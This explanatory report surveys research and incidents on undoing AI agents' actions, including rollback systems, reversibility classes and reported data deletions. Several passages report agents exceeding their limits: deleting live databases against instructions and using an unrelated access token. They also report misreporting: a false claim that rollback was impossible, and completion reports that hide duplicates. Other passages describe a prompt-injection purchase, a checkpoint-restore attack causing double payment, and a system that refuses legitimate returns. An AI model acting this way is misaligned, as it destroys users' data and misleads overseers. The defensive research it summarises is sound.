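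The colleague's edit is harder to handle automatically. Restoring the database to a checkpoint from before the sale would erase the phone number and every other change made in that hour. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* warns of a similar problem when several agents work on the same data, because undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. In the shop, a cautiously designed program would compare the record with the version the agent created, find the new phone number and ask a person what to do.

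Delaying an agent's outgoing actions would leave less to undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Cordon, which holds outgoing actions in an outbox and checks the whole sequence before releasing them. That would have helped the shop only if the check had caught the misread question. The same paper describes Planarian, which restores local data from a checkpoint and runs recorded compensating actions for changes elsewhere. The compensating part works only if those actions exist and succeed.

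### Acting first and undoing later

The usual safeguard is for a person to approve an agent's action beforehand. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting the agent act and having the person judge the result. They argue that people often find a result easier to assess than a proposed command, but they would still want someone to check the process behind an audit report.

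The software GoEx offers two ways to undo a change to a database. It can keep a transaction open until the user approves the result, which guarantees a clean reversal but can make other users wait. Or it can commit the change immediately and have a language model write a command that reverses it. Other users can then carry on, but the reversing command may be wrong, so GoEx first tries the action and its reversal on a small imitation of the database. For files within one chosen folder, it can use Git, a program that keeps earlier versions.

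Actions on web services are harder to undo because GoEx has no control over the services' data. Developers can supply a list of actions and their reversals. Otherwise, the language model proposes a reversal. GoEx records whether the reversal worked to avoid repeating mistakes, but this doesn't prevent the first mistake, which could be serious.

For actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email, Patil and colleagues recommend limiting the possible damage in advance. For example, a user could let the agent read email but not send it. GoEx did this crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and releasing only the matching credentials. The paper presents a design and does not measure how often the reversals succeed.

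### What triggers a repair, and who carries it out

Undoing is still uncommon in agent research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Four systems take very different approaches to it.

| System | When it undoes | What it stores | Who carries out the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | An attempted fix has made a cloud service worse | Checkpoints and a list of executed actions | A separate undo agent |
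| RAC | A tool fails, and neither a retry nor an alternative works | A log of every tool call, with its inputs and result | A program outside the model |
| AgentRewind | The agent decides that it is stuck | The agent's memory and its working files | A program, using the checkpoint the agent chose |
| AIR | The agent finds harm that matches a prewritten rule | Rules for recognising and repairing harm | The agent, following the rule |

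Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repairs failures in cloud services. *POLAR* (2026) explains that STRATUS treats each attempted fix as a transaction and uses a single severity score to decide whether to keep it. The decision therefore depends less on an agent's opinion of its own work. This method suits cloud services, which constantly produce data about their condition, but no comparable score exists for whether a shop should have charged a customer.

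*POLAR* also objects that in systems such as STRATUS, people can inspect the undo sequence only after it has run. POLAR's method works out a recovery sequence in advance, so a person can read it before approving the action.

RAC, the system built by Perera and colleagues, works from a log. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and a hotel, and the car booking then fails. RAC proceeds as follows:

1. It retries the car booking if the error looks temporary.
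2. If that fails, it asks a language model for an alternative tool.
3. If that fails too, it reads the log and puts the completed actions in reverse order.
4. It finds a compensating tool for each action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and takes the inputs, such as the booking reference, from the log.
5. It runs the compensating tools and adds a summary to the agent's memory, so that the agent knows the bookings no longer exist.

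Developers can specify the compensating tools, or the maker of a tool can include them in its description. Otherwise a language model chooses them. If RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the action as having had no lasting effect. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless actions, such as printing a line of text, have no reversal either. But RAC could also skip a sent email without warning that it can't be undone.

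*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's memory and workspace files every time the model makes a decision. If the agent judges that it is getting nowhere, it can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the memory and files together and adds the note to the memory. It can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a request to another company's service.

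AIR (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) stores repair instructions instead of earlier states. Each rule is written in ordinary language and has a trigger, a check and a repair. One rule applies when an agent in a simulated home pours a liquid. The agent checks whether the liquid landed on an electrical appliance and, if so, switches the appliance off and cleans up. AIR then ends the original task and has the agent write a new rule to block similar plans in future.

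The systems also differ in how far back they go. RAC reverses every logged action that it can, while an agent using AgentRewind can keep its earlier work. Zhai and colleagues recommend going back to just before the earliest action that both conflicts with what the user now wants and can't be exactly reversed. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting again, but discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

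### How well the repairs worked

The success rates below can't rank the systems, because each test measured something different.

| System | Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Two benchmarks of cloud failures | Earlier repair agents | At least 1.5 times their success rate |
| RAC | Nine runs with failures that the instructions did not mention | Same agent told to recover: 3 of 9; SagaLLM: 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
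| AgentRewind | 82 engineering tasks | Carrying on: 62%; starting again with notes: 78% | 88% |
| AIR | 143 incidents in a simulated home and 47 in web browsing | No outside system | 134 and 43 repaired |

Chen and colleagues obtained the STRATUS result on AIOpsLab and ITBench, and it held across several models. It measures how often the whole system fixed a failure, so it doesn't show how often the undo agent correctly restored the earlier state.

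RAC's main competitor, SagaLLM, has a language model plan the whole task and its compensating steps in advance. Unexpected failures forced it to replan repeatedly. In one extra test without a spending limit, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. But Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM's published code to get it to run, so the original might have done better.

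RAC did not always use fewer tokens than the alternatives. In the group-booking task, it was faster than SagaLLM but used twice as many tokens. In a set of telecom support tasks, it used 176,000 tokens and completed 99% of the tasks, while an ordinary agent used 49,000 tokens and completed 1%, mostly declining the rest. When a machine broke down permanently, RAC used 76,000 tokens and 58 seconds per run, compared with SagaLLM's 80,000 tokens and 202 seconds.

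In the AgentRewind test, each task had between 5 and 12 requirements, and a checking program reported the first one the agent had failed. A run ended after five consecutive failures on the same requirement. In one task, an agent had to repair software and catalogue image files without changing six deliberately damaged ones. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that continued after the mistake could not recreate the original files exactly. An agent that started again recovered the files but lost its finished repairs, and failed in all 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and completed the task.

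The checking program gave agents a clear signal that something was wrong, which an office agent often wouldn't have. Zhuang and colleagues also built the benchmark themselves, although AgentRewind also did better than carrying on in an existing benchmark, 83% to 79%. They set no limit on time or tokens, and they don't report the running cost or how much storage the checkpoints need.

In a third test of AIR, programming agents caused 567 incidents. AIR repaired all 122 in the categories that Xiao and colleagues considered repairable. The other 445 were in categories they classed as irreversible, such as reading or deleting sensitive files, and AIR could only try to prevent these from happening again. The researchers had also based the rules on the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so AIR was tested on risks its rules were written to catch.

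AIR's checks for harm made safe tasks take 44% longer in the simulated home and 40% longer in web browsing. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but the agent failed 27 of the 35 browsing tasks for other reasons, so many of them tested AIR only partly.

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations and test environments. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found only one study of the reliability and scaling of agent applications in production.

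### Can the agent direct its own recovery?

An agent directing its own recovery can use its understanding of the task, but recovery fails if the agent doesn't recognise its mistake or can't work out the remedy. Recovery from an outside log is more predictable, but it works only if the log shows that something went wrong and the system has a way to reverse each action. Perera and colleagues compared an agent instructed to recover from failures with the same agent using RAC. They tested each setup with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model.

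| Failure | Agent told to recover, Gemini | Agent told to recover, GPT-5.4 | RAC, Gemini | RAC, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

RAC clearly helped the weaker model. With GPT-5.4, the two methods had the same score, and both failed every run of the booking task, which required cancelling two successful bookings. Perera and colleagues suspect that the model made things up. RAC was vulnerable to this because, in these tests, it relied on a model to choose the compensating tools and their inputs. Having a developer pair each tool with the one that undoes it would remove that weakness, but three runs per task are too few to show how much difference that would make.

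Xiao and colleagues compared repairs that followed AIR's written instructions with repairs the agent had to devise itself. In the simulated home, the agent repaired 92% of incidents with the instructions and 81% without them. In web browsing, the figures were 98% and 77%, but the 98% leaves out incidents that AIR failed to detect. Counting those as failures lowers it to 91%. The instructions also cut repair time in the simulated home from 29 seconds to 22. Someone has to write them, however, and when a language model did so, some were impossible to carry out, such as "restore deleted file".

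AgentRewind shows why an agent's memory and its surroundings need to be restored together. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the memory but not the files, the success rate fell to 44%, below the 62% of agents that were never rewound. Restoring both but discarding the agent's note gave 51%, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes. Even the full system often failed once an agent was badly stuck. It rescued 30% of 50 failed runs, compared with 8% for an agent that carried on without rewinding.

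One remedy is to have something other than the working agent decide when to roll back. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can request a rollback, but a separate language model reviews the request and decides. The reviewer also checks the agent's work at intervals for problems the agent has missed. The system keeps lessons from the abandoned attempt separate from facts about the current state. Otherwise the shop's agent might remember creating a customer record and try to use it after the rollback had deleted it. The system raised average success rates by up to 6.6 percentage points across three benchmarks.

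The glove purchase would be difficult for all these methods. All three tool calls succeeded, so RAC would detect no error unless the developer had added a check for unusual orders. WSO2, the software company behind RAC, acknowledges that RAC doesn't handle wrong results that raise no error. It also says that RAC doesn't yet account for cancellation fees, so RAC would treat the shop's $12 loss as a complete recovery. With AgentRewind or AIR, the firm would be relying on the agent to recognise its own mistake just after it had followed a seller's hidden instructions.

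### How a restored agent can pay twice

Returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint can cause new harm. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent pays again and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

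Banks and payment companies use unique payment references to detect repeated requests, as Khan's SoundGate does with its keys. This works with ordinary software, which can save the reference and resend an identical request. A restored agent writes the request again, often with a new reference, which makes the bank treat it as a new payment.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring a checkpoint can make an agent repeat a payment, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. Because the test used one model and a deliberately placed checkpoint, it shows that the fault can happen but not how common it is. They also found user reports of repeated or leftover effects in twelve agent frameworks, none of which guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

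Restoring an agent can also revive a permission that it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to a point when it still held the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. This attack worked in both attempts against a service that checked only the token's signature, but a service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt.

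ACRFence, the defence that Zheng and colleagues propose, keeps a record of external effects that survives when the agent's memory goes back. It works in four steps:

1. A program between the agent and its tools logs every irreversible call, including its arguments and the response.
2. After a restoration, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally change, such as the time and the reference number, and looks at the recipient and the amount.
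3. If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, the program returns the old response without running the call again.
4. If the call differs, for instance because it names another recipient, the program blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. It also warns the agent before it reuses a spent token.

In the example, the restored agent would receive the bank's original confirmation and continue without paying again. The comparison could still go wrong, because a customer may want to send Bob $500 twice, and an attacker might disguise a repeated payment as a new one. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but have not built the defence. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) provides a working repair of the same general kind, after measuring how five frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint.

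A record of effects helps less when nobody knows whether an action took effect. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests of how well agents recover from faults, includes a case in which a payment company charges a card but its reply is lost, so the agent receives only a timeout. If the agent tries again with a new reference, the customer may pay twice. If it assumes the payment failed, the charge may stay in place with nothing in the log to prompt a refund.

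The safe response is to ask the payment company before doing anything else. In *Agent libOS* (2026), the software that runs the agent does not repeat an action with an unknown outcome until it has enough evidence of what happened. That evidence has to come from the service. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compared the recovery systems published in 2026 and found that none removes the need to check with outside services about actions already sent to them.

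## Which actions can be undone, and what has been recovered in practice?

Before an agent acts, its operator needs to know whether the action can be undone, because this affects which actions the agent should take on its own. Researchers have proposed several ways to sort tool calls by how reversible they are. Reports of agents deleting data provide a practical test because they show whether the owners got the data back.

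### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi count an action as exactly restorable only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone has saved the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The principal can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

In the glove example, the firm therefore needs both a saved copy of its stock database and permission to overwrite the current one, which wrongly lists 400 cartons. A log may show the old figure without giving anyone the ability to write it back. Restoring the database is also enough only if nobody outside the firm has relied on the wrong figure. If a customer has already ordered some of the 400 cartons, restoring the database doesn't settle that order.

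Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes. The examples below follow their own labels.

| Class | Meaning | Example of a tool call | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading rows from a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Meets all three conditions | Saving a new version of some code in Git | Act, then tell the user |
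| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Overwriting rows in a database | Never act alone |

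The difference between R1 and R2 can be small. An agent that creates a database table can delete it again. In SQLite, a widely used database program, this sometimes leaves behind a harmless, empty internal table, so the database is not exactly as it was.

A call with several effects is classed by the one that is hardest to undo. A tool that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. So does any message to an outsider, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because the recipient may have read it.

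An operator can lower the class of some calls by saving the earlier state first. Overwriting database rows becomes R1 if the operator's software first confirms that it has saved the old rows and can restore them. If the save fails, the call returns to R4. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of an email. The classifier only checks for the confirmation, so an incomplete or unusable backup would still lower the class.

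### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They classed 333 tools as having no effect. Of the other 203, which do change something, they classed 115, more than half, as irreversible.

MCP already lets the maker of a tool label it as read-only, destructive or able to affect outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these built-in labels into the classes used in their own registry and could compare the two for 481 tools. The two disagreed on 118 tools, about a quarter. The built-in labels implied a higher class than the registry for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. Ten tools that the registry classes as irreversible had built-in labels that amounted to "read-only".

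Some of the disagreement was inevitable because the built-in labels cannot express compensation. But if an operator required approval for everything from R2 upwards, switching from one set of labels to the other would change the decision for 61 tools. With the built-in labels, 20 tools would run without the approval that the registry labels would require.

The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help, so this comparison can't show which labels are right. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Among the 31 tools that the registry labelled as exactly restorable, only one rating matched and the other 30 were higher. One reason for such differences is that a reviewer may count everyone who might notice a change,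 while the registry's labels don't count incidental notifications.

An operator should therefore be most sceptical of a label that promises exact restoration. Such a label would also do the most harm if it were wrong, because the agent would act without asking.

### Would the classes have stopped an attack?

Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks and counted how often the rules would have required a person's approval. In 47 runs, a prompt injection had achieved the attacker's goal, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of these.

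| Rule | Harmful actions held for approval | Requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before the most severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that changes data | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Five classes, plus a rule against leaking data | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

Once the agent has read some data, the rule against leaks classifies any call that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible. This includes opening a web page, since an agent can leak a secret by putting it in the page's address.

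All 11 additional actions were held because of this treatment of web pages. When Waghmare and Sufi treated opening a page as ordinary reading, the rules based on the five classes held only 18 harmful actions, the same number as a rule of asking before any action that changes data.

The agents did not run again with the rules in place, so the replay shows only when a person would have been asked for approval. That person might still have approved the attack, as Anthropic's testers usually did with dangerous commands. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request for approval.

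### When a restoration destroys someone else's work

Restoring a saved copy can erase later work, such as the phone number that a colleague added to the shop's customer record. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent had edited. In some tests, a colleague then made a legitimate edit before anyone tried to undo the agent's.

The comparison covered three methods of undoing an agent's edit to a file. The simplest restores the whole saved file. A more cautious method does so only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. A three-way merge compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current version to work out who made which changes. Each result in the table was the same for all four files tested.

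| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole file | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Leaves the file for a person to fix |

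Databases had the same problem. After an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted that row, but a check against the database's earlier state would have passed because the two matched exactly. With Git, a command meant to undo the agent's saved version instead removed a colleague's newer version from the history and left the agent's in place.

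A test of recovery therefore has to check both that the agent's mistake is gone and that later work is still there. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs. They also made the edits one at a time, but in an office somebody could be typing while the restoration runs.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on software the agent doesn't control. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text, then used the browser's command to reopen them. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from a rich text editor. The tool call is "close tab" in every case, so an operator can't tell from its name alone whether a user's draft can be recovered.

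### POLAR: finding the way back before acting

Waghmare and Sufi look up a tool's class, while *POLAR* searches for the particular steps that would reverse a proposed action. A person first writes a list for each field of work, such as airline bookings, stating which tool undoes which. Before the agent changes anything, the software looks for a matching entry and checks it against the current data. It then scores each step of the way back:

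- **An exact reversal** scores *w*, a number up to 1 that expresses the list-writer's confidence in the entry.
- **A reversal that works only under some condition** scores *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- **Compensation** scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* stands for what remains afterwards, such as a cancellation fee.
- **An irreversible action or an outside side effect** scores 0.

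The lowest-scoring step determines the score of the whole sequence:

score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …).

In the main test, POLAR refused any action with a score below 0.80. Suppose the person writing the list assigns a confidence of 0.9 that a tool can cancel a booking, and a loss of 0.1 for the cancellation fee. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, so the agent may book. With a loss of 0.2, the score falls to 0.72 and POLAR refuses. The confidence and loss values are that person's judgements, not measured rates of successful recovery.

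The test ran six models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in three fields. POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and field. On airline tasks, four of the six models' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two models, which had scored highest on those tasks without POLAR, did worse with it.

Most models also did worse on shop tasks. GPT-OSS-120B's score, for example, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which are listed as having outside side effects, although customers may well have asked for them.

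The airline gains may not have come from POLAR's search for a way to undo actions. In a further test, the researchers removed every kind of entry except exact reversals. The airline list has none of those, so POLAR refused nearly every change, but the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Weaker models may have done better simply because they made fewer changes. The scores also don't show how much harm POLAR prevented, because nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless.

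POLAR also never runs the recovery steps to check whether they work. Its main advantage over a simple refusal is that a person can inspect the reason for refusing, for instance that the list contains no way to reverse a flight change.

### Measuring how much of a task is reversible

Zhai and colleagues give a whole task a single number, the reversibility ratio. It is the share of the available tools that either change nothing or have an exact reversal:

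ρ = (harmless tools + exactly reversible tools) / all tools available for the task.

Suppose the purchasing agent has eight tools, which let it search the web, open a page, read email, check stock, update the stock database, place an order, pay and send email. The first four change nothing, and the firm can exactly reverse a stock update. These five tools out of eight give a ratio of 5/8, or about 0.63.

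An operator can calculate this ratio before the agent starts and raise it by removing tools the task doesn't need. But the ratio doesn't measure how serious an action is or how often the agent takes it. Adding three more search tools would raise the purchasing agent's ratio to 8/11, or 0.73, without making the €18,000 payment easier to recover.

Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that are hard to undo. For the purchasing agent, that would be six in a run of 16 steps. This bound follows only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often, but a real purchasing agent might open a dozen pages before placing an order.

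Researchers also disagree about which class an action belongs to. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat it as irreversible because the sender can't make the recipient forget it. If an operator lets agents take compensable actions within a budget but never irreversible ones, this choice determines whether the agents can send email at all.

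### How often deployed agents do things that nobody can undo

The best field data come from a single company, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through the company's public interface. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer.

That is roughly 8,000 calls in the sample. If these were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). But they probably cluster in certain jobs, so many agents would make none and a few would make many.

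The figure of 0.8% is a share of calls. It is far below the 21% of tools in the registry that are irreversible, possibly because agents call a few harmless tools thousands of times and rarely use the others. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times in one task.

The figure is also uncertain. Anthropic's model Claude labelled the calls one at a time and could not distinguish actions in real systems from tests. Customers may also have had human checks or backups that didn't appear in the data, so a deleted file may still have been recoverable.

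The share may have risen since Anthropic collected the data in late 2025 and early 2026. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 agent tools. Tools that change something, rather than only read, rose from 27% of downloads in January 2025 to 65% in February 2026. Agents now have many more ways to alter things, although downloads don't measure use and many changes are reversible.

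Agents don't seem to take extra care with actions that nobody can undo. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents with faults that left it unclear whether a call had succeeded. The agents were no more careful about repeating an irreversible action, such as sending an email or posting a comment, than a reversible one. In 90% of the 1,279 runs where the agent carried out at least one action twice, it reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain, so a person who read only its final report would have had no reason to look for a duplicate.

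### What agents have deleted, and what came back

Deleted data should be one of the easier harms to repair, because everything can be restored from a complete copy. Five reported cases had very different outcomes.

| Case | What disappeared | Where other copies were | What the owner recovered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live business database | In versions that Replit had saved | The database | Unclear |
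| Google Antigravity, December 2025 | The contents of a developer's D: drive | No backup reported | Nothing, despite recovery software | Permanent loss |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database and the backups stored with it | At another site, under the cloud host's control | All the data, according to the host | About two days |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | 48,218 project files | In a Git history in the same project, also damaged | Nothing | Permanent loss |
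| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | The finished edit of a television season | In a backup system that failed | Only the raw footage, which had survived | Broadcast postponed from November to 2027 |

In the Replit case, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding service's agent. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to make no changes. The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

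A user asked Antigravity, Google's programming agent, to clear a project's cache of temporary files. TechRadar's *Googles antigravity AI slettet en utviklers harddisk og ba deretter om unnskyldning* reports that the agent ran the command on the whole drive, with a setting that suppressed warnings. The agent then suggested data-recovery software, but it did not recover the user's files.

The developer in the Claude Code case asked the agent to rebuild a copy of a project. The agent wrote its own clean-up program, which removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds and put back 7,332 from an older copy, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The only source is a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted. Git would normally have kept earlier versions, but the program also damaged the folders where Git stores them. GitHub could have held a copy on another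 company's computers, but the developer admitted to not having used it properly.

### Did PocketOS get its data back?

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, its programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a set of credentials failed to match. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud host Railway. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request, which deleted the live database and the backups in the same volume within nine seconds.

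When Crane published this account on the Saturday, the newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. The company had restored it and was helping customers rebuild recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

Railway recovered the PocketOS data. Abdelwahab gives the company's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying the customer is running again "with all their data". Some descriptions of the case leave out the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, records "significant data loss".

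*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was restored 30 minutes after they got in touch with each other on the Sunday. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full". Nobody outside the two companies has published a check of this, but Crane had criticised Railway harshly in public and would have had little reason to stay silent if three months of bookings were still missing.

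The conflicting accounts therefore describe different days. Railway customers can schedule their own backups, and Railway separately stores disaster backups at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request also made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, so PocketOS could not see that a recent copy still existed.

Restoring the whole database did not undo all the harm. On Saturday, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Railway's recovery also raised the problem Waghmare and Sufi found in their file tests. PocketOS had been running on the three-month-old copy, so restoring Friday's database could have erased anything customers had entered over the weekend, unless somebody merged the two.

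### The lost television season

Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet claim that the production company Mastiff gave an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show Mastiff makes for the broadcaster TV4. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the backup system failed.

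It is uncertain whether an AI agent deleted the edited season of the Swedish reality show The Challenge. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* traces how the broadcaster TV4's explanation changed. TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted independently. TV4 later attributed the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. That could still include a person giving an agent too much access, and TV4 has not published its investigation.

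The case is useful evidence about recovery regardless of who or what deleted the files. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can make the season again, but one of Aftonbladet's sources estimated that several hundred days of work were lost. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027. Rebuilding from raw material produces a new edit, which is neither restoration nor compensation, and takes nearly as much work as the original edit did.

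### What separated recovery from permanent loss

Recovery depended most on whether a working copy existed somewhere that the deletion didn't reach. PocketOS got its database back because Railway had a copy at another site. The Claude Code user recovered nothing because the earlier versions were in the same project as the files, and one faulty program damaged both. The speed of the deletion made little difference, since PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds and the Claude Code user had 103 seconds.

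A copy also helps only if somebody knows about it and can use it. The PocketOS deletion was not exactly restorable under Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions, because PocketOS could not write the data back itself. The restoration took 30 minutes, but the company was without its data for about two days and spent much of that time trying to get an answer from Railway. Lemkin could have lost time similarly by believing Replit's agent. An agent's statement that data is gone is weak evidence, since the agent may lack information about the service's backups.

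Railway has since added a 48-hour delay when a program asks it to delete a volume. This moves the commit point two days later, and until then the customer can cancel the deletion without calling anyone. Railway's website already had this delay, but the older route that the agent used deleted volumes at once. Railway now also delays the deletion of backups.

Such a delay protects against only one way of destroying data. A few weeks after the PocketOS case, the Railway customer docrocket-mad asked for help on the company's forum in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command inside a database had deleted the records of an active business. The post doesn't mention an agent, but an agent with access to a database could run the same command. The customer pointed to Railway's disaster backups, but according to the reply marked as the solution, those safeguards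 apply when someone deletes a volume. Here the volume was intact and only its contents were gone, so Railway could not reverse the command without the customer's own backups. The customer had saved the database's remaining files and was trying to reconstruct the records from them.

These cases can't show what share of deletions end in permanent loss, because a company that restores a backup in ten minutes has little reason to publicize the incident. Several of the accounts each come from a single person who was angry or embarrassed. All of the cases also involve losses that somebody noticed almost immediately.

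An agent that quietly corrupts a few records could be harder to recover from than one that deletes everything, because clean backups may expire before anyone notices the damage. Railway's *Backups* states that the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If an agent started entering wrong prices and nobody noticed for two weeks, every daily backup would contain the error, and the newest clean copy might be a weekly one from up to seven days before the error began. Restoring it in full would discard as much as three weeks of legitimate work. After three months, every scheduled backup would contain the error.

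## What can be done when undoing needs another party's consent?

A backup restores only what its owner controls. In the glove example, the €18,000 is in the seller's bank account and the email that ended the old contract is in the supplier's mailbox. The firm can ask for its money back and send a correction, but the seller and the supplier decide whether to agree.

How much the firm depends on the other party's goodwill varies with the system the agent used. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have rules under which money can be taken back from an unwilling seller. Nothing comparable exists for an email that somebody has read or a customer list that a stranger has copied.

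### How a card dispute moves the loss

Suppose a consumer asks an agent to buy a replacement water filter that normally costs $40, and the agent buys the wrong one for $80. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that handles disputes for merchants, explains who pays at each stage. If the consumer used a credit card, the dispute runs roughly like this:

1. The consumer complains to the issuer, the bank that provided the card.
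2. The issuer decides what type of complaint it is and credits the consumer's account, at first with its own money.
3. The shop's bank passes the $80 loss on to the shop and adds a fee.
4. The shop accepts the loss or contests it with evidence about the order.
5. If the shop wins, the consumer has to pay after all. If it loses, it bears the cost, unless it has no money left, in which case its bank does.

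The outcome depends heavily on what the consumer complains about.

| Complaint | Who usually bears the loss | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer never authorised the payment, and the agent paid through a card network's agent programme | Issuer | A failure to meet the programme's authentication rules |
| The consumer never authorised the payment, and the agent typed in the card details | Shop | An extra identity check at checkout, which agents often can't complete |
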